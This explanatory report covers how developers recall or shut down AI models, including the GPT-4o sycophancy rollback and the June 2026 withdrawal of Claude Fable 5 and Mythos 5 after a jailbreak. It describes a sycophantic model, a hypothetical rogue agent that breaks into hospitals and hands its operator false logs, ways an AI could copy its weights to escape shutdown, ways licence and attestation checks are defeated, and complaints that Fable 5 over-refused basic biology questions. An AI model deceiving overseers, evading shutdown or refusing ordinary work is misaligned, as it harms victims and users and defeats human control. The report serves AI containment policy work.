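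OpenAI started releasing a ChatGPT model update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. It monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

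Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. The rollback took only one of those days, and OpenAI spent most of the others finding out that it had a problem. Changing the system prompt was much quicker than rolling back because it left the model in place and changed only its instructions. For the same reason, it is a weaker measure, and it would be little use against a model that ignored instructions.

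OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the new model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

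An automatic trigger based on user ratings might well have missed this fault, since flattery tends to get good ratings. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to measure, and to add tests for sycophancy.

Conditions for the rollback were nearly ideal. OpenAI controlled the service, had a recent version that users already knew, and faced no attacker trying to keep the new version running. A developer dealing with a rogue AI might have only the first of these advantages.

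### How a shutdown can fail

Closing the API cuts off customers, but the company's researchers may still be running the model on other machines. Staff can also overlook a copy, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a full record of who has access to a model, how they access it, and where each copy runs. Without this record, staff have to search for copies during an emergency.

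Internal shutdowns can also be partial. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume, and many were still paused on August 18.

Stopping a model doesn't cancel the passwords and access keys it has collected. The developer can revoke those for its own systems, but only the organisations that issued the others can revoke them, as Hugging Face had to do after the July break-in. If an agent has posted a password somewhere, another agent or a person could use it after the shutdown. The developer therefore needs to preserve the agent's records, search them for passwords and keys, and warn the organisations that issued them.

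Agents can also leave ordinary programs on other people's machines, which may keep running or start at a set time without further inference. A malicious software package like the one Mythos 5 published on PyPI can spread after the model that wrote it has stopped. An agent might also write a program that sends requests to another company's model, perhaps with a stolen access key. Even if the first developer then shut down its own model completely, the attack would continue on the other company's model until that company noticed.

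The replacement can have the same fault as the model it replaces. An earlier version is convenient because customers' software already works with it, but it may share much of its training with the faulty model. In the antiviral scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company provides no model through the service until it has checked whether older models would also seize computing power. It also cancels planned fine-tuning of the faulty model.

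GPT-4o may be a mild example of this. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before the April update. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre later said that GPT-4o in general was especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. If that is right, the rollback restored a version with a milder form of the same fault.

A developer can reduce this risk by testing the fallback for the same danger before an emergency. Choosing a much weaker fallback also helps if the danger comes from an advanced ability, such as designing pathogens, but helps less if it comes from a behavior that weaker models share.

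### Customers who depend on the model

Shutting a model down can hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger. If a hospital or an electricity company relies on the model, people could die when it suddenly stops working. This problem didn't arise when Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours or when Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, because other businesses hadn't yet come to rely on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer to shut down a model that thousands of products use.

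The developer may also hesitate because it could lose revenue and reputation, and customers may move to a less careful competitor. Some users become attached to a model even when alternatives exist. VentureBeat describes a user movement to preserve GPT-4o, which Terre considered evidence of the problem because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

These are good reasons to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, but much weaker reasons to leave a dangerous model running for everyone. A developer can often start with a narrower correction, such as blocking the attacker or switching off web access, and go further if that fails. At least one bill would write graduated measures like these into law. If the developer has to cut off most customers, it can use an allowlist to keep the model available to the few who urgently need it.

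An allowlist offers little protection if attackers can break into the accounts on it. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters of a second company, whose model then gives out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. The second company considers limiting access to its most trusted customers, but decides against it because the leaked model is good enough at hacking for the attackers to break into those customers' accounts. Vetting customers also doesn't help much if the danger is a rogue AI, because even an honest customer's request runs the model.

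Customers who can't stay connected need a backup. The paper suggests an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and proposes that developers require one in their contracts. The backup has to work when it is needed, so a hospital that plans to return to manual work needs enough staff who still know how to do it, and a customer that plans to switch models needs to have tested its software with the replacement. For some uses, even a prepared backup may not be good enough. The paper gives the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start.

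Preparation also lets a developer act on less evidence. Managers will want to be nearly certain of the danger if a false alarm would shut down an emergency service. With a tested backup that can take over within minutes, they can act on a suspicion and restore the model later if the alarm was false.

Developers might make the decision easier still by offering refunds or credits on terms agreed before release. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies pool the cost of withdrawals through a mutual insurance club, like those shipowners use. The club would need rules against free riders, or careful companies could be paying for the risks that careless ones take.

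## Stopping a model on cloud platforms and in customers' own systems

A developer that sells a model through other companies may need their help to stop it. How much help depends on who operates the model, and the product's name is a poor guide to that. Three arrangements are common:

- Managed service: the cloud-hosted mode, as on Amazon Bedrock.
- Developer-run platform: customers buy through a cloud company, but the developer operates the model, sometimes on the cloud company's machines.
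- Private licence: the customer-held mode, on hardware that the customer owns or rents.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who can disable the model | What the developer can see | Fine-tuned versions and reserved capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | In the cloud company's accounts | The cloud company | Only what the cloud company's terms allow; on Bedrock, no prompts or logs | The cloud company has to find and stop them |
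| Developer-run platform | On machines the developer operates | The developer, or the cloud company if it owns the machines | Requests and answers, within its privacy terms | The developer has to find and stop them |
| Private licence | On the customer's hardware, possibly encrypted | The customer; the developer only if it built in a control | Nothing, unless the customer sends it records | The customer has to find and stop them |

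A single cloud platform can sell models under more than one arrangement. Microsoft hosts many of the models in Foundry, manages the hardware and processes customers' prompts. Anthropic operates Claude itself, even on Microsoft's machines. Google's Vertex AI sells Google's own Gemini models alongside other developers' models. Google can withdraw Gemini without consulting anyone, but withdrawing another company's model involves both companies.

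### Withdrawing a model from a managed service

Anthropic can't access the accounts that run Claude on Bedrock, so it has to ask AWS to stop the model. AWS already uses software to block Claude Fable 5.2 for accounts that don't let AWS keep and review their prompts. Bedrock either lists the model as "unavailable" or rejects the request with an error. AWS could presumably use a similar block to withdraw a model from everyone, and the cloud companies did cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

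The rule on reviewing prompts shows that a developer can influence a service it doesn't run. AWS reviews this traffic because the developer made human review a condition of access to the model, and AWS consults the developer before exempting a customer from data retention. A developer could prepare for a recall in the same way, by using its contract to require a contact on duty day and night, a deadline for withdrawing a model, and written confirmation that every copy has stopped.

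Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. An hour may not be enough if the developer first has to find the right person at the cloud company and persuade them that the danger is real. The two companies would save time by agreeing beforehand on what evidence is enough.

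Finding evidence is particularly difficult on Bedrock because the developer knows the model best but AWS has the records. AWS's engineers may not recognise a dangerous pattern in the prompts, and Anthropic's engineers can't see the prompts. The records may also be in several places, because when Bedrock sends a request to a data centre in another region, any record AWS keeps stays there.

Customers' fine-tuned versions can outlast the original model. Some fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original, so removing the original disables it. Other fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model and produces a complete new one. The cloud company can stop both kinds because both run on its machines, but it needs a record of which versions came from the dangerous model. If it blocks only the original's name, it may miss the fine-tuned versions.

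A customer can also reserve capacity by paying a cloud company to keep hardware ready, often for months. The customer doesn't get the weights, and the cloud company can still disable the model. But the reserved copies may have a different address from the public service, so they need their own entry in the recall plan. The cloud company may also owe the customer a refund, and the contract should specify who pays for it.

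### Platforms that the developer runs

Customers can sign in to Claude Platform on AWS with an AWS account and pay through AWS, much as they do with Bedrock. But Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's systems, according to its *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic can therefore make any correction there that it can make to a model on its own API.

The difference matters even for measures milder than a shutdown, such as lowering rate limits. AWS lists Anthropic as the manager of rate limits on Claude Platform and itself as the manager on Bedrock. To slow a wave of automated attacks, Anthropic could lower the limits directly on Claude Platform but would have to ask AWS to lower them on Bedrock. The two services also draw on separate pools of computing capacity, so stopping the model on one leaves it running on the other.

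New features reach Claude Platform the same day they reach Anthropic's own API, but Bedrock customers wait for AWS to integrate them. A safety fix that also needed integration could reach Bedrock late. It might then be safer to withdraw the model from Bedrock until the fix is ready, since blocking a model takes much less engineering than changing how it works.

Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that when Claude runs on Microsoft's hardware in Foundry, Microsoft's infrastructure receives the requests and runs the inference. To stop the model, Anthropic can stop the software, or Microsoft could cut off the machines if Anthropic were slow or unreachable. Microsoft might have trouble cutting off only the right machines, since it would need to know which ones were running the dangerous version.

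Anthropic can also see some of what happens on Microsoft's hardware, because automatic safeguards can flag content and send it to Anthropic's safety team, according to InfoQ (2026). That would help in an investigation, but some customers dislike it. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user whose client, a large Dutch bank, reportedly forbids the use of Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, though it's easy to see why a bank would object. Seeing more of what customers do may help a developer notice a danger sooner, but it may also put off cautious customers.

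### Keeping control over licensed weights

Under a private licence, the developer can lose the ability to monitor and stop the model, sometimes just because the product is installed differently. Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, used AWS's Bedrock service for inference in some of its older installations. Newer ones can run the model on graphics chips (GPUs) in the customer's own system. AWS could cut off a model running on Bedrock, but the customer may have to stop one running on its own GPUs.

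Often the developer can tell the customer about the danger and ask it to switch the model off. An honest company that learns its model is helping intruders get into its network has strong reason to agree. The developer needs a technical control for customers who are unreachable, unwilling or unaware that anything is wrong. It has three main tools, which work best together.

The simplest way for a developer to keep control of a model on a customer's server is to encrypt the weights. The customer's server then has to fetch a key from the developer before it can load the model. To recall the model, the developer stops giving out keys. This prevents new copies from starting, but a copy that is already running has the decrypted weights in memory and doesn't need the key again. On an ordinary server, an administrator can also copy those weights out of memory, which gives the customer an unencrypted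 file that works without the developer.

Expiring licence keys can stop copies that are already running. The software that runs the model checks a file signed by the developer and stops when the date in the file has passed. To keep the model running, the customer has to get a new file before then. This can work without an internet connection, because someone can bring in the new file on a disk.

Expiring licences can be slow to stop a dangerous model. With a 30-day licence, the developer might have to wait up to 30 days, or 15 on average if the danger is equally likely to come to light on any day. A one-day licence shortens the wait, but then a licensing server outage of more than a day could stop the model for every customer. For an air-gapped site, someone would have to bring in a new licence file every day.

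A customer can also cheat by setting the computer's clock back or by removing the date check from the software. Removing the check takes some skill, but a model that is good at finding flaws in programs could probably help. A customer with an unencrypted copy of the weights doesn't need to do either, because it can run the weights in other software that doesn't check for a licence.

Attested hardware makes both kinds of cheating harder. It combines confidential computing, which keeps the program in protected memory, with an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. Recall would then work as follows:

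1. The customer's machine sends an attestation to the developer's key server.
2. The server checks that the chip is genuine and that the program is the approved one, with its licence check intact.
3. If so, the server sends the decryption key into the protected memory, where the customer can't see it.
4. The program asks for a new key at regular intervals and shuts down if it doesn't get one.
5. To recall the model, the developer tells the server to refuse.

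This lets the developer recall a model from a machine it doesn't own, but only as long as the protection works. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which let them forge one. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard for an intruder to get, but a customer who keeps the machine in its own building already has it.

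An air-gapped machine can't reach the developer's key server. The customer can run a key server on site, but then the customer decides whether to turn it off. Alternatively, the developer can issue keys that last for months, but then a shutdown may have to wait until the keys expire, as with a long licence.

### A licensed model at a mid-sized firm

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which the developer has none of these controls. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model and fine-tunes it to build an agent for commercial hacking. The agent runs on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

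Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. It also gives the firm false logs that show nothing unusual.

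The developer gradually loses control of the model. Once it delivers the weights, it can no longer watch requests or block accounts. When the firm fine-tunes the model, the developer's safety tests become less informative because they measured a different version. By the time the agent is attacking hospitals, the developer may have only the contract to rely on. It can accuse the firm of breaching the licence and demand a shutdown, but the firm may check its logs and honestly reply that its agent has done nothing wrong.

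The firm could still turn off its servers, but it has no reason to, which makes this case harder than one where a customer refuses. Someone would need to show the firm evidence the agent couldn't have altered, such as a victim's network records or the data centre's traffic logs. If the firm still didn't act, the next party on the white paper's ladder of responses would be the data-centre operator.

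A one-day licence might have ended the attack much sooner, because the developer could have refused to renew it without having to convince the firm first. But the licence check would have to still work after the fine-tuning, and the agent would have to be unable to tamper with it, even though the agent has expert hacking skills and runs on the server that enforces the check. With attested hardware, the developer would also need to approve the firm's changed version of the model, so it would at least learn that this version existed.

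None of this would help until someone told the developer about the attack. The victims would trace it to the data centre and perhaps to the firm, but that might not lead them to the company that trained the original model. With a register of licensed customers and their server addresses, the developer could recognise its own model in another company's incident report.

### Why a customer may not want a remote off switch

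Anyone who depends on a model has reason to worry about who else can turn it off. A supplier could threaten to shut it off in a dispute over prices. A hacker who took over the key server could cut off every hospital that used the model. Governments can also order a supplier to cut off users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June 2026 order in which the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After that order, a foreign customer that had accepted a remote switch as a safety measure might reconsider.

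A contract could reduce some of these risks by requiring the developer to get a second signature from an independent body before withholding keys, or to give notice except in defined emergencies. But each safeguard against wrongful shutdown takes time to satisfy, and that delay could be harmful if the model really is dangerous.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

This conflict reached the US courts in 2026. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the US Department of War (the Pentagon) under contracts that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.

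The Department's reasons came largely from a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited the refusal and the company's ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, which he took as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

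Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, answers that the company had no way to do this. Anthropic says that once Claude is running in a secure government system, the company can't see how the Department uses the model, change it or shut it down, and has "no back door or remote kill switch". The model doesn't change on its own, and the Department can test each version before using it. Anthropic's engineers can work on the system only if the Department gives them access and supervises them.

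Anthropic also argued that the accusation made little sense, because a company planning sabotage would have accepted the contract quietly instead of arguing about it in public. The Department had also allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage. Michael disputed the technical account and filed a declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery.

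If Anthropic's description is right, the company couldn't have recalled Claude from these systems in an emergency either. If it had discovered that a version of Claude was secretly pursuing its own goals, it could have warned the Department and offered a replacement, but only the Department could have turned the model off. The brief was written to reassure a customer, but it also describes how little a developer can do about a model on a classified network.

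On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one against Anthropic. The majority held that the 2018 law on supply chain security covers the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function. It concluded that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

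Bot Mutiny reports that the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a sound argument that customers depend on the developer, even if there is no hidden off switch. A customer can refuse all updates, but its model will soon fall behind, and when it accepts one it is relying on the developer again. But an update is a very slow way to stop a dangerous model, and the Department could test it before installing it, so the influence that worried the court would be of little use in a recall.

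Anthropic had also argued that the Department should have tried narrower measures, such as acceptance tests for the model or limits on particular missions. The court accepted Hegseth's preference for a complete break over a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a supplier openly enforcing restrictions in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

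The ruling gives a developer that wants military customers a reason to keep as little control over its models as possible and to say so, although it doesn't forbid remote off switches and the dispute began over contract terms, not a recall. The military would then be responsible for noticing a fault and stopping the model, so it would need its own monitoring, staff who can recognise a misbehaving model, and a direct line to the developer for warnings.

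It would also need a way to stop quickly. On March 6, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. The deadline gives some idea of how long a large customer may need to find every use of a model and move the work elsewhere. This was a planned replacement, though, and the Department could presumably disconnect a dangerous model much faster.

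A federal court in California had reached a different result on August 27, in a case about a parallel designation under another law. It found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Both rulings can stand because the laws define supply chain risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition.

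In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that the California court paid too little attention to the customer's position. Thayer argued that the military faces uncertainty when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over its lawful uses. That concern is reasonable even if the government also acted out of spite, and it would apply to a supplier with no political views.

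On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

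## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer that evening, and Fable 5 remained unavailable for about 18 days. The US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in public use, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

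Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic, from three cloud companies and through many products built on those services. The case therefore gives an unusually full record of a recall across several channels.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against attack.

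US government staff had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. They had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had money to lose from a shutdown. It has not publicly explained why it called, and its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security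 risks and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited an unspecified "national security threat", and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both were still online when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m.

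The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and threatened criminal and civil penalties. At 8:50 p.m., Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended both models.

Anthropic shut the models down quickly once it had a legal order. But by then about a day had passed since Amazon's warning, and Anthropic and the officials had spent much of Friday arguing about whether the danger was real. Anthropic refused the request but cooperated with the order, so the three and a half hours are weak evidence of how long a recall would take if the developer fought the order too.

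### Why an order about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export rules exempt lawful permanent residents but treat any organisation incorporated outside the United States as foreign.

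Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa, for example, would still have had access. Anthropic would have had to check each user's citizenship, but it had no reliable way to do this in real time and no time to build one, because the order took effect immediately.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that people may reach a model through an internal tool, an autonomous agent or software that chooses a model automatically. Anthropic might then see only the company's account. Given the threat of prosecution, a complete block was the only safe way to comply that evening.

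A developer can narrow a correction only by distinctions its systems can already make. Anthropic could block an account or a model version in minutes, but it could not do the same for users of a particular nationality. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, thinks the focus on foreigners probably arose just because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that it could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The Commerce Department did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until two weeks later, and the exemption covered only Mythos 5.

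### How the shutdown reached each channel

Anthropic's 8:50 p.m. notice covered its app and its API, according to a copy on the outage-tracking site IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS told Bedrock customers 36 minutes later that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The models may have gone offline slightly before or after these notices. Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

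Companies whose products used Fable 5 through Anthropic or a cloud company then had to adjust to its withdrawal. GitHub (2026) suspended the model the same day in every version of Copilot, its programming assistant, and left the other Claude models available. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled it at 11:04 p.m., if the times in Pulsetic's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026) are in UTC, as they appear to be. The web hosting company Netlify posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning that requests to the model were failing. These companies didn't hold the weights, so they could not have kept Fable 5 running by delaying or refusing to act.

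The Commerce Department could reach all these channels with one letter because Anthropic could stop its own services and ask the cloud companies to stop theirs. Amazon could presumably have withdrawn Fable 5 from Bedrock by itself on Thursday evening, but customers could still have used the model through Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

What happened to work in progress depended on each customer's software. A program that requested Fable 5 by name and had no fallback model would get an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can switch to a fallback model when the chosen one is unavailable, according to documentation quoted in a Japanese analysis, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, so some sessions may have continued on another model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check that a substitute was acceptable before switching, since they might have promised their customers a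 particular model or have to validate a new one.

Neither model resisted the shutdown. A rogue AI that learned of the government's 1 p.m. call would have had nearly eight hours to copy its weights elsewhere or start programs on other machines. The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw an ordinary closed model from several companies' services in one evening, but it doesn't test whether the same steps would contain a model trying to escape.

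### How the models came back

The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

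This was the kind of allowlist that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for customers who urgently need a model. It worked for Mythos 5 because Anthropic had offered that model only to a small, vetted group. Fable 5 was available to the general public, so an allowlist would have excluded nearly all its users.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The worldwide recall thus ended with an extra filter, which is one of the mildest deployment corrections. The model itself was unchanged, according to Zheng's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (2026),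 an announcement from the hosting company Vercel.

The filter made the model less useful for some people. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. Within days, users also complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for joint research. According to Lutnick's summary, quoted by the think tank AEI, Anthropic also agreed to report "any malicious activity" to the government. In AEI's view, the Commerce Department "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols.

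Anthropic planned to restore its own services on July 1 and the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful request at 2:50 a.m. Eastern on July 1, when it was still June 30 in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Bedrock may therefore have come back at about the same time as Anthropic's own services, or before them.

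But only part of Bedrock was working. The tester got answers through a route that uses US data centres, but the worldwide route returned errors. A third route, which AWS had advertised at launch, returned an error saying that the model did not exist. The tester couldn't identify the cause, and some errors may have come from the account's settings.

| Channel | Went off (Eastern time) | Came back (Eastern time) |
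|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's app and API | June 12, notice at 8:50 p.m. | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | June 12, notice at 9:26 p.m. | Partly working by 2:50 a.m. on July 1 |
| Notion | June 12, 11:04 p.m. | July 1, 6:08 p.m. |
| Mythos 5, for approved US organisations | June 12 | From June 26 |

Status pages and news sites were sometimes wrong about whether Fable 5 was back. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks early, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) retracted a report that the model had returned around June 18.

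### Whether the jailbreak justified a recall

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Rozenshtein reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

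Semafor reported that some people in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence there was. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company.

Anthropic set out its objections the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

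Anthropic's own later tests supported its case. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

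But these comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Someone who got past the safeguards once might have gone further, and Anthropic says the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who had received the report the previous evening could not easily know how far the technique would go. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts checked, but a much weaker one for keeping Fable 5 off for 18 days, during which Anthropic's testers could compare it with other models and the company could add a filter.

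Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it took little more than an ordinary request. A shared scale might have shortened Friday's argument, though the two sides could still have disagreed about the scores.

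Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), compared this to describing a product as a munition and said that "eventually a government takes you at your word". Others suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way. Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

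### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect without public consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

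The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for concern about such users, but no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country.

Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

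The Commerce Department's best reply may be that remote users could extract some of the model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rules, which cover the release of technology to foreigners inside the United States, exclude programs in the form that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

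Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed from the first evening, as most companies facing criminal penalties probably would, so the order had the effect of a recall whether or not the law supported it. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

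### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) lists the suspension as the longest incident in the past year and puts the typical length of an Anthropic incident at five hours. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models, which must have prevented a good deal of harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it.

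The people defending computer systems lost a useful tool. Approved US organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

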